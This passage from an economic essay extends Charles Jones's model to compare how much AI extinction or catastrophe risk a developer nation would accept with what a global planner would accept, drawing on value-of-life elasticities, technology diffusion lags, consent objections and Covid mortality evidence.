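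National prestige can also raise the cutoff. Citizens may feel pride if their country builds the most powerful technology in history, so an analyst might add a little wellbeing to every year of the successful outcome. On Jones's scale with gamma at 2, adding 0.2 points a year to the 6 points of an average American life raises the cutoff from 4.9% to 7.6%, a larger increase than infinite consumption would produce.

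The addition is large, though the compressed scale makes it look small. At today's incomes, people would lose 0.2 points by giving up a sixth of their consumption. Before counting prestige at that rate, the analyst would need evidence that citizens would give up that much consumption every year for their country to be the one that built the system. Leaders may value the prestige far more than citizens do, and counting their pride as the nation's welfare would bring back the gap between leaders and citizens. Security or income gained by staying ahead of a rival would benefit citizens directly, but it belongs in the calculation as fewer expected deaths or higher consumption, not as prestige.

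## The risk a global planner would accept

The global planner counts about 25 times as many deaths as a developer nation with 4% of the world's people, but also about 25 times as many people who stand to gain. Because population cancels out of Jones's formula, the two would have the same cutoff if everyone gained equally from AI and valued their own life equally. Any gap between their cutoffs must come from differences in what people gain, how much they already have, or how they trade money against risk.

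### Averaging the national cutoffs

A country's cutoff is the gain from successful AI divided by welfare with successful AI. For a nation of average Americans with gamma at 2, that is 16.7 divided by 341.7, or 4.9%. The planner does the same division after adding up both quantities across the world:

planner's cutoff = total gain ÷ total welfare with AI

A country's total gain is its own cutoff multiplied by its total welfare with AI (its population times its welfare per person). Substituting that into the formula shows that the planner's cutoff is an average of the national cutoffs, weighted by each country's share of the world's total welfare with AI.

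The planner's cutoff therefore always lies between the lowest and highest national cutoffs. Large countries have more influence on it, and so do countries whose people would live especially well if AI succeeded, because they have more to lose in a catastrophe. A developer nation with 4% of the world's people has little influence on the average.

For example, suppose everyone in the world consumes as much as an average American, but people in the developer nation have a gamma of 1.01 and everyone else has a gamma of 2. On Jones's figures, the developer nation would accept a 35% risk and everyone else 4.9%. A planner who gives a year of life at today's consumption the same value everywhere would accept the average, 6.7%. The developer nation would accept about five times as much risk as the planner, purely because its people have different preferences.

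The planner has to make that kind of assumption about value because an average requires a common unit. Setting a national cutoff means comparing each person's life with AI to the same person's life without it, while setting a global one also means comparing people with each other.

### The two-country example

Real countries differ most obviously in income. In the two-country example, the developer nation has 4% of the world's population, and the rest of the world consumes 40% as much per person. Everyone has the same utility function, with a gamma of 2 and a ceiling of 7 on yearly wellbeing. AI raises growth from 2% to 10% everywhere on the same day, and a catastrophe kills everyone. The figures are new calculations using Jones's formula, and he did not publish them.

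If consumption per person in the developer nation is set to 1, a person in the rest of the world consumes 0.4. Wellbeing this year is then 7 − 1/0.4, or 4.5, for a person in the rest of the world, compared with 6 in the developer nation. Over time, welfare per person in the rest of the world is 350 − 62.5, or 287.5, without AI and 350 − 20.8, or 329.2, with it.

| | Developer nation | Rest of the world | Whole world, per person |
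|---|---|---|---|
| Share of population | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| Welfare without AI | 325 | 287.5 | 289 |
| Welfare with AI | 341.7 | 329.2 | 329.7 |
| Gain | 16.7 | 41.7 | 40.7 |
| Risk cutoff | 4.9% | 12.7% | 12.3% |

The planner would accept two and a half times as much risk as the developer nation would. People in the rest of the world gain more from growth because they are further from the ceiling, and they lose slightly less in a catastrophe. They also make up nearly 96% of the average, so the planner's cutoff is almost the same as theirs.

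The median estimate of catastrophe risk in AI Impacts' survey is 10%. At that risk, a developer nation that counted only its own citizens would hold back, while the planner would go ahead. The nation would be too cautious because it would ignore how much foreigners would gain.

Jones doesn't calculate a global cutoff, but he expects poorer people to accept more risk. He told SIEPR that wealthy countries like the United States may therefore not be the most willing to risk AI running amok.

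His simpler model, in which society chooses how long to run a dangerous AI, gives the same pattern. If the AI carries a 2% risk each year, average Americans would shut it down immediately, but people who consume 40% as much should run it for about seven and a half years, until their consumption has roughly doubled, and accept a total risk of 14%.

### How the value of life changes with income

All of this depends on giving everyone the same utility function, which implies that poorer people would pay a much smaller share of their consumption for safety. With gamma at 2, the ratio of the value of a year of life to annual consumption is 7 times consumption minus 1, where consumption is measured relative to the developer nation's. The ratio is 6 in the developer nation and 1.8 in the rest of the world. If an American consumes $40,000 a year and someone elsewhere consumes $16,000, a year of life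 is worth $240,000 to the first and $28,800 to the second. The American consumes 2.5 times as much but values a year of life more than 8 times as highly.

If the value of life were instead proportional to income, the ratio would be 6 in both places. People in the rest of the world would then gain and lose in the same proportions as Americans, so the cutoff would be 4.9% for the developer nation, the rest of the world and the planner, whatever weights the planner used. The whole gap in the example therefore comes from the assumption that poorer people value their lives at fewer years of consumption than richer people do.

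Economists describe this relationship with the income elasticity of the value of a statistical life, which is roughly the percentage by which that value changes when income changes by 1%. An elasticity of 1 means the value is proportional to income. The shared utility function implies an elasticity of about 2.3 between the two income levels in the example, which is higher than most of the evidence supports.

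Masterman and Viscusi, in *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life*, used surveys asking people what they would pay to reduce a risk of death. They found an income elasticity of about 1.0 in lower-income countries and 0.55 in richer ones, and reported that studies of wages in dangerous jobs give similar results.

Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe (2019), in *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis*, prefer an income elasticity of 1.5 for low- and middle-income countries, meaning that the amount people would pay for safety falls by about 1.5% when their income falls by 1%. They expect poorer people to spend a smaller share of their income on safety because food and other urgent needs come first. American figures imply that an average American would pay nearly $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, which is most or all of a year's income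 in the poorest countries.

Their evidence is thin. They found 26 usable studies, from 15 countries, none of which is still classed as low-income. They set aside 12 results as implausibly high or low, and the remaining 15 implied elasticities from 1.1 to 2.6, with an average of 1.5. The results they dropped included those that put the value of life, relative to income, well above the American level. Excluding these removes most evidence for an elasticity below 1, so the average is better evidence of the effect's size than of its direction.

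Two newer reviews use an income elasticity of 1.0 as their main figure. The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* (2025) puts the value of a statistical life at $8.5 million in the United States and $2.7 million worldwide. It advises analysts to test 1.5 for low- and middle-income countries and 0.5 for high-income ones. The other review, *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* (Pega, Momen and colleagues, 2026), was led from the World Health Organization. It tests 1.5 for low-income countries and 1.2 for middle-income ones, and describes the 1.2 as expert judgment. In the poorest countries, moving from 1.0 to 1.5 cuts the average value of a statistical life from $360,000 to $60,000.

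The next table applies these elasticities to the two-country example. Every row uses a gamma of 2 and a 4.9% cutoff for the developer nation, and assumes similar remaining life expectancy in both countries.

| Income elasticity | Value-of-life ratio in the rest of the world | Cutoff, rest of the world | Cutoff, planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (proportional) | 6.0 | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 1.2 | 5.0 | 5.7% | 5.7% |
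| 1.5 | 3.8 | 7.2% | 7.1% |
| 2.3 (shared utility function) | 1.8 | 12.7% | 12.3% |

With the range of elasticities that the reviews recommend for poorer countries, the planner would accept a risk between 4.9% and 7.1%. That is at least as much risk as the developer nation would accept, but the difference is much smaller than the 12.3% figure suggests, and both would hold back at a 10% risk. The 12.3% figure is still possible, since some of the studies that Robinson and colleagues kept point to elasticities above 2.

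Other rich countries, by contrast, may want more caution than the United States. The OECD puts the value of a statistical life in the European Union at $8.4 million, almost the same as in the United States, although American income per person is much higher. A country with 70% of American consumption and the same value of life in dollars would have a ratio of 8.6 and a cutoff of 3.5%.

A planner might prefer to use one value of life for everyone, because a death in Chad matters as much as a death in Texas. The OECD recommends separate values by default but accepts that a single value can be appropriate for policies that affect many countries, such as those on climate change. Using the American figure everywhere would raise the ratio in the rest of the world to 15 and lower the planner's cutoff to a little over 2%. The planner would then treat deaths equally but turn down gains that poorer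 people would want, because it would be applying a value of life that only richer people can afford to act on.

The value of a statistical life measures how much of their own income people would give up for their own safety. It is lower for poorer people, but that doesn't mean their lives matter less. The planner needs to know it to judge whether the gamble is good for them, and can still give everyone's wellbeing equal weight.

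### Where the shared utility function fails

The 40% figure is probably too high. Pega and colleagues assume that the value of a statistical life is proportional to income, so their estimates of $13.4 million for the United States and $3.76 million for the world imply that average world income is about 28% of the American level, after adjusting for prices. Excluding Americans from the world average lowers this to about 25%, though these ratios are for income rather than consumption.

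The shared utility function can't be applied to much lower levels of consumption. At about 29% of American consumption, the value-of-life ratio falls to 1, and below that a year of life is worth less to a person than what they consume in it. Jones, crediting the economist Sherwin Rosen, notes that this makes little sense, because people would surely give up a year's consumption to be alive to have it.

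At still lower incomes, the results become absurd. Below about 14% of American consumption, a year of life scores less than zero, implying that the person would be better off dead. On Pega and colleagues' figures, average income is about 12% of the American level in lower-middle-income countries and below 3% in low-income countries. Below about 7% of American consumption, even a lifetime of steady 2% growth scores less than zero, so the model implies that people should prefer certain extinction to carrying on without AI. Hundreds of millions of people live on such incomes and plainly want to go on living. Jones fitted the formula to average Americans, and the mistake is applying it to people with a small fraction of their income.

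An analyst can avoid this by setting the value-of-life ratio separately for each country, as in the table of elasticities, and never letting it fall below 1. Robinson and colleagues similarly don't let the value of a statistical life fall below 20 times yearly income, because an average adult in the countries they study has at least 20 more years to live and should value that time at no less than the income it would bring. With gamma at 2, a ratio of 1 gives a cutoff of 18%, so no country in the example could have a higher cutoff, however poor it was, unless AI also lengthened lives.

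### Gambling with people who have not agreed

The planner's cutoff comes from adding up some people's gains and other people's losses. One objection is that no net gain, however large, justifies risking the lives of people who have not agreed to the risk. Most of the people whom frontier AI might kill have no vote in the countries that build it and no way to opt out.

Someone who takes this objection seriously might replace the average with the lowest national cutoff. AI could then go ahead only if the risk were acceptable to every country, judged by what its own people would gain and lose. The planner's average can't guarantee this, because it is above the most cautious country's cutoff unless all the cutoffs are equal.

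In the two-country example, the lowest cutoff is the developer nation's own 4.9%, so the lowest-cutoff rule would forbid going ahead at an 8% risk. The planner would go ahead, because doing so would reduce expected welfare by 10.7 units for each person in the developer nation but raise it by 15.3 units for each person elsewhere. There are 24 people elsewhere for each person in the developer nation, so the total gain is about 34 times the total loss.

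The rule therefore protects the rich country from a gamble that the rest of the world wants, and the developer nation would meet it by following its own interests. It would constrain the developer nation only if other countries had lower cutoffs, which could happen if their people valued their lives more highly relative to income or if the gains from AI reached them late.

People who reject the rule point out that holding back also affects people who haven't agreed to it. A family in a poor country may miss out on a much higher income because voters in a rich country would rather be safe. Defenders of the rule can answer that failing to help people is less serious than exposing them to a risk of death, and that a government can reverse a decision to wait but can't reverse an extinction. Whether the rule is right depends a good deal on whether the difference between failing to help and imposing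 a risk matters morally. Jones's model doesn't include that difference because it compares only outcomes.

Another reply is that unanimity is too strict a rule for governing. Countries routinely license power stations and build roads that will kill some people who objected to them. If the lowest cutoff among countries should set the limit, the lowest cutoff among individuals arguably should too. Very rich people have cutoffs close to zero, and some people would refuse any risk at all. A defender of unanimity can reply that ordinary risks are different because they leave survivors, who can compensate the victims' families and change the policy.

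Those who stand to gain could also try to pay those who don't to agree. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) studies a related problem within a single economy. In its model, households that can't protect themselves through financial markets may veto AI development that is efficient for society as a whole, and the government can tax the owners of AI and give the proceeds to those households.

Payments work less well in the two-country example because the reluctant country is the rich one. At a risk of 6%, the developer nation would agree only if its consumption doubled on the first day. The rest of the world would have to give about a tenth of its consumption every year to people who already consume two and a half times as much. It would still be better off than without AI. At 8%, no payment would be enough, since even infinite consumption raises the developer nation's cutoff only to 7.1%.

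Even a risk below every national cutoff doesn't strictly answer the objection, because a cutoff is an analyst's estimate of what people would accept, and people can refuse a gamble that is good for them according to a model. Consent would require asking them, by a vote or some other means. Haggstrom's standard, the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population, would come closer to consent. If people voted as the two-country example predicts, a world majority would approve any risk up to 12.7%, slightly more than the planner would accept. If Haggstrom is right that most people would refuse even 1%, the value of life that economists infer from wages and surveys is a poor guide to how people would vote.

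## The delay before poorer countries gain

The planner's cutoff of 12.3% in the two-country example assumes that faster growth starts everywhere at the same time. Earlier technologies often took decades to reach poorer countries, but the risk of extinction has no such delay. A diffusion lag, the years between the developer nation's gains and similar gains in another country, therefore lowers the planner's cutoff but leaves the developer nation's at 4.9%.

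### Adding a lag to the two-country example

The cutoffs below assume that the rest of the world keeps growing at 2% a year until the lag ends, then grows at 10% a year. Jones doesn't model a lag, so these cutoffs are new calculations that extend his formula, again with gamma at 2.

People in the rest of the world have 287.5 units of welfare each without AI, and would gain 41.7 units if faster growth began at once. Each year of delay shrinks that gain in two ways. The gain comes a year later, and the effective discount rate takes off 2% for that. People are also 2% richer by the time it comes, and with gamma at 2 the same speed-up in growth is then worth about 2% less to them. The gain therefore shrinks by about 4% for each year of lag:

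gain = 41.7 × e^(−0.04 × lag)

cutoff for the rest of the world = gain ÷ (287.5 + gain)

The gain halves with roughly each additional 17 years of lag. For a lag of 20 years, the gain is 18.7 units, so the cutoff is 18.7 divided by 306.2, or 6.1%. The planner's cutoff also counts the developer nation, which gains its 16.7 units immediately but has only 4% of the people.

| Diffusion lag | Gain per person, rest of the world | Cutoff, rest of the world | Cutoff, planner | Cutoff, developer nation |
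|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7 | 12.7% | 12.3% | 4.9% |
| 10 years | 27.9 | 8.9% | 8.7% | 4.9% |
| 20 years | 18.7 | 6.1% | 6.1% | 4.9% |
| 30 years | 12.5 | 4.2% | 4.2% | 4.9% |
| 40 years | 8.4 | 2.8% | 2.9% | 4.9% |

A developer nation that counts only its own people is more cautious than the planner when the lag is shorter than about 26 years, but takes risks the planner would refuse when the lag is longer.

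If the lag is 40 years and the risk of catastrophe is 4%, the developer nation goes ahead because each of its people gains 3.0 units of expected welfare. Each person elsewhere loses 3.4 units, and people elsewhere outnumber the developer nation's 24 to 1, so their total loss is about 27 times the developer nation's total gain.

At a 10% risk, the planner would go ahead only if the lag were shorter than about six years. The developer nation would hold back regardless of the lag.

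The 26-year figure depends on the shared utility function and its high income elasticity of 2.3. The next table repeats the calculation with the lower elasticities that the reviews recommend for poorer countries. It gives the cutoff for the rest of the world, which is almost the same as the planner's.

| Income elasticity | No lag | 10-year lag | 20-year lag | Lag at which the order reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
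| 1.0 | 4.9% | 3.3% | 2.3% | Any lag |
| 1.2 | 5.7% | 3.9% | 2.7% | About 4 years |
| 1.5 | 7.2% | 4.9% | 3.4% | About 10 years |
| 2.3 (shared utility function) | 12.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% | About 26 years |

If people in poorer countries value their lives in proportion to their incomes, even a short delay before those countries gain from AI leads the developer nation to accept more risk than is globally optimal. If the value of life has an income elasticity of 1.5, a delay of a little over ten years is enough.

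Assuming a sudden switch from 2% to 10% growth is also too simple. The rest of the world might gain something early on from cheaper imports or free software. If it grew at 4% a year during a 20-year lag, the planner's cutoff would be 8.5% instead of 6.1%, about the same as with a 10-year lag and no early gains.

### Medicine that stays at home

The gap is much larger if AI also lengthens lives, but only in the developer nation. Suppose AI halves mortality there, as in Jones's medical case, while the rest of the world gets only faster growth, after a 20-year delay. The developer nation's cutoff rises to 29%, and the planner's is about 7.5%, because the medicine adds 133 units of welfare per person in the developer nation but only 5.3 per person averaged over the whole world. At a 10% risk, the developer nation would now go ahead and the planner would not, the reverse of their choices in the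 example without medicine or a lag.

The assumption that the treatments never reach anyone else is extreme. If the treatments and the faster growth both reached the rest of the world after 20 years, the planner's cutoff would be about 25%. If both arrived after 10 years, it would be about 30%, slightly above the developer nation's cutoff. Delay reduces the value of medicine more slowly than the value of growth, because an extra year of life is worth no less to people who have become richer in the meantime. Whether poorer countries ever get the treatments therefore matters more than whether they wait 10 years or 20.

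The history of HIV drugs suggests that poorer countries would benefit from AI, but late. Combination treatment turned HIV from a usually fatal infection into a manageable one in rich countries from 1996. It cost more than $10,000 a year per patient at first, and very few Africans could get it. In the early 2000s, generic manufacturers cut the price to a few hundred dollars and foreign donors began paying for treatment on a large scale. As a result, it became widely available in Africa roughly a decade after it had in rich countries, and millions of people died of AIDS in the meantime.

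HIV may be a favorable case, because a daily pill is easy to copy and distribute, and donors took an unusual interest in the disease. AI-designed treatments that need advanced hospitals or specialist staff could take longer. Scientists already knew how to make the HIV drugs, so the decade was the time it took to lower prices and organize delivery. Governments and firms could shorten that part of the lag through benefit-sharing.

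### How long earlier technologies took

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, applied a similar method in 139 countries to 31 technologies, including newer ones in computing and renewable energy. The average lag was 41 years.

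The averages of 41 and 45 years count from a technology's invention, but the diffusion lag in the example starts when the developer nation benefits, which may be years later. Even rich countries took a long time to adopt many of these technologies, so the lag between countries is shorter than the averages suggest. Putting 41 or 45 years into the formula would make the planner much more cautious than the developer nation, but it would overstate the difference.

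Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *World Technology Usage Lags*, used a measure closer to the one in the example. For ten technologies in 185 countries, they calculated how many years earlier the United States had used each technology as intensively as the country did. These lags were often similar to lags in income, meaning how many years earlier the United States had been as rich as the country was.

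At 2% growth, a country that consumes 40% as much per person as the United States is about 46 years behind. If its lag in using AI were just as long, the planner's cutoff would be 2.4%, half the developer nation's. A 46-year lag is probably too pessimistic for AI, because newer technologies have spread faster than old ones. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that differences between countries in the use of a typical technology shrank by about 4% a year, a rate that halves a gap in about 17 years. The differences shrank three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

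A technology can also reach a country without being used much there. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2018) separates late arrival from limited use for 25 technologies in 139 countries. It finds that the use of a technology over time follows a curve of much the same shape in every country. Late arrival shifts the whole curve to the right, and limited use shifts it down. If the first tractors reached a country in 1950 and most farmers there still can't afford one, its curve is shifted both ways.

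They found that over two centuries the lags of poor countries moved closer to those of rich ones, while the gap in intensity of use grew. Early lags were long, with a mean of 130 years for the mechanical spindle (1779) and 110 years for ships (1788), according to Marginal Revolution's *If technology has arrived everywhere, why has income diverged?* (2018). Lags account for a significant part of the divergence in incomes in the nineteenth century, and the growing gap in intensity accounts for the divergence in the twentieth. The intellectual property organization's working paper put intensity in developing economies at 53% of the level in advanced ones.

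A country can therefore get a new technology quickly and still gain much less from it. If the rest of the world waits 20 years and then grows at 5% a year rather than 10%, the planner's cutoff falls from 6.1% to 4.1%, which is below the developer nation's. Halving the growth rate is only a rough stand-in for shallower use, which may reduce a country's total gain without slowing its growth forever. But it shows why counting only the years until a technology arrives can overstate how much risk the planner would accept.

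### Who uses AI now

AI is spreading much faster than spindles did. Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each country who used a generative AI product during a given period. The table's first three rows come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), and the last comes from Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026), a press report on the next edition. The Global North roughly means the richer countries, and the Global South the poorer ones.

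| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | South as a share of North |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 57% |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 57% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 56% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 56% |

The gap is widening in percentage points, as Microsoft says, but the ratio of the North's share to the South's has hardly changed, so both groups are adding users at about the same proportional rate. In the second quarter of 2026, the South's share rose by 0.8 points. At that pace it would reach the North's early-2025 level around the middle of 2028, a lag of about three years.

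A three-year delay would lower the planner's cutoff only from 12.3% to 11.1%. But anyone who tries a chatbot once in the period counts as a user, and a single use may do little for their income. According to Infobae, people in the South also use AI more to learn and acquire new skills, while those in the North mostly search for information and recommendations.

The estimates are also indirect. Microsoft starts from anonymized data on the use of its own products and adjusts for how many people have computers and phones (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring AI Diffusion*). The estimates rely more on those adjustments in countries where most people go online only by phone.

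The poorest countries are further behind than the South's average suggests. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found AI use below 10% in parts of sub-Saharan Africa and Asia, and the gap widened sharply where income per person was under $20,000 a year. It estimated that nearly four billion people lack the electricity, internet connection or computing they need to use AI. In the South as a whole, 66% of people have internet access and 48% have basic digital skills, compared with 90% and 70% in the North. Languages with little written material online, such as those of Malawi and Laos, also hold AI use down, even after allowing for income and internet access.

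Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that a country with 1% higher income per person has about 0.7% higher use of Claude per working-age person. A country with 40% of American income per person would therefore use Claude about half as much per working-age person as the United States. Strauss (2026), in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, reanalyzed Anthropic's data and found that the relationship doesn't hold among middle-income countries, where much of the world's population lives. If he is right, a middle-income country's use of AI depends largely on things other than its income, and those may be easier to change.

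The data on whether poorer countries are catching up are mixed. In January 2026 Anthropic reported "no evidence that low use countries are catching up", or that high-use countries were pulling away, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Ranks Among Top Claude Users But Anthropic Flags Widening AI Divide*. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 Report* then found that the 20 leading countries' share of per-person use had risen from 45% to 48%. Within the United States, by contrast, low-use states were catching up, and the January report estimated that they could draw level in two to five years. These figures cover only Claude, which isn't available everywhere, so they may be a poor guide to countries where people mostly use other models.

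The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) found that the share of firms using AI in developing countries has risen rapidly to match the share in the United States. In Nigeria, this applies to formal businesses, according to Nairametrics' *Microsoft warns Africa risks becoming AI consumer, cites weak adoption* (2026), so it excludes the street traders and small farmers who make up much of the workforce. The World Bank also found wider gaps for more complex uses of AI, and between large and small firms. Earlier technologies also reached poorer countries but were used less intensively there.

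Many poorer countries may also get access to powerful models soon after rich ones do. Developers of open-weight models publish their trained models, so anyone with enough computing power can run them, and these models have usually followed the best closed ones by months rather than decades. The benefits can take longer to arrive than the models. A hospital in Malawi can download a model on the day of its release, but it still needs electricity, staff and records before the model improves anyone's health. Access could also get worse, since the World Bank found that the share of new notable models that are open has fallen steadily since 2020.

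The planner's cutoff depends on how long AI takes to improve incomes and health in poorer countries, and nobody has measured that lag. The World Bank expects AI to raise productivity much less in developing economies than in advanced ones if current levels of exposure and adoption persist. But its *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) argues that, if governments act quickly, AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century. That would require better electricity, internet connections, skills and institutions, which are slow to build. In sub-Saharan Africa, nearly a third of rural schools have no reliable electricity.

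A lag of 26 years therefore looks long for AI, but a lag of 5 or 10 years in income doesn't. If the income elasticity is between 1.2 and 1.5, a 5- or 10-year lag is enough to lower the planner's cutoff to the developer nation's or below it.

### Countries that could lose income

AI might also make a country poorer. If its people would have lower incomes even when AI succeeds, without longer lives to make up for it, they would gain nothing by risking extinction, so their cutoff is zero.

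Poorer countries have often grown by selling goods and services that their workers can produce cheaply. India and the Philippines, for example, earn large sums from call centers, software and office work for foreign companies. If AI did this work for less, those companies could stop buying it from these countries. Investors might also move their money to the countries that own the AI and the data centers, leaving less for factories and roads elsewhere.

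A country can face foreign competition from a technology before it gets the technology itself. British machine-spun yarn and cloth reached India long before most of the machines did, and put many Indian hand spinners out of work. Buyers gained from cheaper cloth, and historians disagree about how much average incomes fell.

There are early signs of the same thing with AI. The World Bank found that generative AI is already changing jobs in South Asia, especially in firms that sell to global markets, and that only a few firms are capturing the value from new AI-related business in developing countries. But most of its evidence so far suggests the opposite. It estimates that generative AI puts 4.5% of jobs at risk of automation in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2% in high-income ones. AI could make workers significantly more productive in 16.2% of jobs in developing countries,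 close to the 18.7% in rich ones. ChatGPT has displaced far more jobs in high-income countries, and employment in developing countries has risen in the sectors most exposed to AI.

These findings are reassuring about present AI, but less so about an AI that raises growth to 10% a year. Jobs in poorer countries are less exposed mainly because more of them involve physical work, which chatbots can't do. An AI that sped up growth fivefold would probably do much of that work too, through robots, so the protection could disappear just as the gains became large. Employment in exposed sectors may also have risen for reasons other than AI. But an AI that powerful would make many goods far cheaper, and poorer countries would benefit from importing them even if they exported less.

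A country can fall behind without losing income. In the example with a 20-year lag, average consumption in the developer nation rises from 2.5 times to about 12 times the level in the rest of the world, and the ratio then stays there. People elsewhere are still better off than without AI, and still have a positive cutoff. The divergence that Comin and Mestieri describe also came mostly from poorer countries growing more slowly than richer ones, not from falling incomes.

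A temporary loss doesn't bring the cutoff to zero either, though a lasting one could. Suppose people in the rest of the world lost a tenth of their consumption for 20 years, then returned to their old path and grew by 10% a year from there. Their cutoff would be 4.9%, compared with 6.1% if they had waited 20 years without the loss.

Under the shared utility function, a permanent fall of about 1.1% in consumption for everyone outside the developer nation would cancel that nation's entire gain from 10% growth. The planner would then accept no risk, while the developer nation would still accept a risk of 4.9%. The threshold is low because people outside the developer nation far outnumber its citizens, and a dollar is worth more to each of them.

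More likely, some countries would lose and others would gain. Suppose a quarter of the people in the rest of the world permanently lost 5% of their consumption, and the others got 10% growth after 20 years. The planner's cutoff would be 4.4%, compared with 6.1% if everyone eventually gained. Most of the difference comes from the first group's missed gains, since the cutoff would be 4.7% if those people neither gained nor lost.

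The planner's average can favor going ahead even when some countries lose. The lowest-cutoff rule would forbid this, because a single country with a cutoff of zero would rule out any risk unless the countries that gained compensated it.

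## Catastrophes that do not hit every country equally

Every cutoff so far assumes that an AI catastrophe kills everyone. A smaller catastrophe could kill many people in one country and few in another. A developer nation that expects few deaths of its own has less reason to be careful, and this can widen the gap between the risk it would accept and the risk the global planner would accept more than a diffusion lag does.

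### The formula for a partial catastrophe

Because only a person's own chance of dying matters in Jones's model, a country's cutoff for a partial catastrophe is its old cutoff divided by the share of its people who would die:

cutoff = cutoff if everyone dies ÷ share of the population killed

The planner adds up gains and losses across the world:

planner's cutoff = total gain from AI ÷ total welfare the catastrophe would destroy

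The welfare destroyed in each country is its total welfare with AI multiplied by the share of its people who die. The cutoffs below are again new calculations that extend Jones's formula, with gamma set to 2. They rest on the large simplification that the catastrophe does not affect survivors' incomes, so survivors still get the full gains from AI.

Suppose the catastrophe kills 10% of people in the developer nation and 30% of people elsewhere, and the diffusion lag is 20 years. The developer nation's cutoff is 4.9% divided by 10%, or 49%. For the planner, AI adds an average of 18.6 units of welfare per person worldwide. The catastrophe would destroy 34.2 units per person in the developer nation and 91.9 per person elsewhere, for a worldwide average of 89.6. The planner's cutoff is 18.6 divided by 89.6, or 21%.

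At a 35% risk, the developer nation would therefore go ahead with a gamble that could kill about 2.3 billion people, including about 32 million of its own citizens, while the planner would refuse. The next table gives the cutoffs for other death rates, all with a 20-year lag.

| Killed in the developer nation | Killed elsewhere | Cutoff, developer nation | Cutoff, planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 4.9% | 6.1% |
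| 30% | 30% | 16% | 20% |
| 10% | 20% | 49% | 31% |
| 10% | 30% | 49% | 21% |
| 3% | 30% | Any risk | 21% |
| 30% | 10% | 16% | 56% |

When death rates are equal at home and elsewhere, the developer nation is slightly more cautious than the planner, as it is for extinction with the same lag. It becomes less cautious than the planner once the death rate elsewhere is about 1.25 times the rate at home. When the rate elsewhere is three times as high, the developer nation accepts 2.3 times as much risk as the planner. Unequal gains alone would produce a gap that large only if the lag were about 50 years.

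If the catastrophe would kill only 3% of the developer nation's people, that nation would go ahead even if the catastrophe were certain. Each citizen would face a 3% chance of dying, less than the 4.9% they would accept in exchange for faster growth. The planner's cutoff would stay at 21%.

The income elasticity of the value of life also affects the cutoff. For a catastrophe that would kill 30% of people outside the developer nation, lowering the elasticity from the shared utility function's 2.3 to 1.5 lowers their cutoff from 20% to about 11%.

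The assumption about survivors' incomes makes all these cutoffs too high. If the catastrophe also ended the gains from AI, so that survivors returned to 2% growth, the cutoffs in the 10% and 30% case would be 34% for the developer nation and 18% for the planner. If it also permanently halved survivors' consumption, the cutoffs would be 23% and 13%. The developer nation would still accept nearly twice as much risk as the planner.

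### Pandemics

Covid is the best recent evidence of how a new disease affects rich and poor countries. *Assessing the burden of COVID-19 in developing countries* (Levin, Owusu-Boaitey and colleagues, 2022) combined studies of infection fatality, the share of infected people who die. At any age, infected people in developing countries were about twice as likely to die as those in high-income countries, but overall fatality was similar because developing countries have younger populations and Covid mostly killed the old. Levin and colleagues also found that infection rates in developing countries were similar at all ages, which suggests that older people there had little protection.

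Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, poor countries seemed likely to be protected by their young populations. *Predicted COVID-19 fatality rates based on age, sex, comorbidities and health system* (Ghisolfi, Almås and colleagues, 2020) used only people's age, sex and existing illnesses to predict a fatality rate of 0.11% in western sub-Saharan Africa and 1.07% in the high-income Asia Pacific region. The paper warned that its predictions for poorer countries were lower bounds, because the underlying data came from countries with advanced health systems. Brookings' *COVID-19 is a developing country pandemic* later argued that higher infection rates and worse survival at each age might have canceled out all of the advantage of a young population.

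Total deaths show the same pattern. Many countries recorded only some of their Covid deaths, so researchers estimate excess deaths, the number above what they would expect in a normal year. *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* gives 14.8 million for 2020 and 2021, 2.7 times the number of reported Covid deaths. *Global Excess Mortality during COVID-19 Pandemic* pooled results from 79 countries and found 76 excess deaths per 100,000 people in high-income countries, 133 in lower-middle-income countries and 150 in upper-middle-income countries.

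Income was only part of the explanation. According to *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates in 204 countries*, the region of central Europe, eastern Europe and central Asia had the highest excess death rate, at 270 per 100,000. The rate was 90 in high-income countries and 24 in the region covering Southeast Asia, East Asia and Oceania. Rickards and Kilpatrick (2023), in *Age-specific SARS-CoV-2 infection fatality rates derived from serological data vary with income*, found that higher national income went with lower fatality among people under 65, but not among older people. They compared only a handful of populations, and New York City, despite its wealth, had higher fatality among people under 65 than most of the others.

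Covid's death rate was roughly twice as high in middle-income countries as in rich ones. With the same ratio in the table, where 10% of people die at home and 20% elsewhere, the developer nation would accept a 49% risk and the planner would accept 31%.

Covid killed only about 0.2% of the world's people in those two years, so applying its pattern to a disease that kills 10% or 20% is conjecture. An engineered disease might kill the young as readily as the old, which would remove the advantage that younger countries had. Unequal access to vaccines could further widen the gap between countries. *Estimates of the Global Burden of COVID-19* found that low-income countries had the worst access because they could spend much less per person. But an attacker might release a disease inside the developer nation, and its own people could then suffer most.

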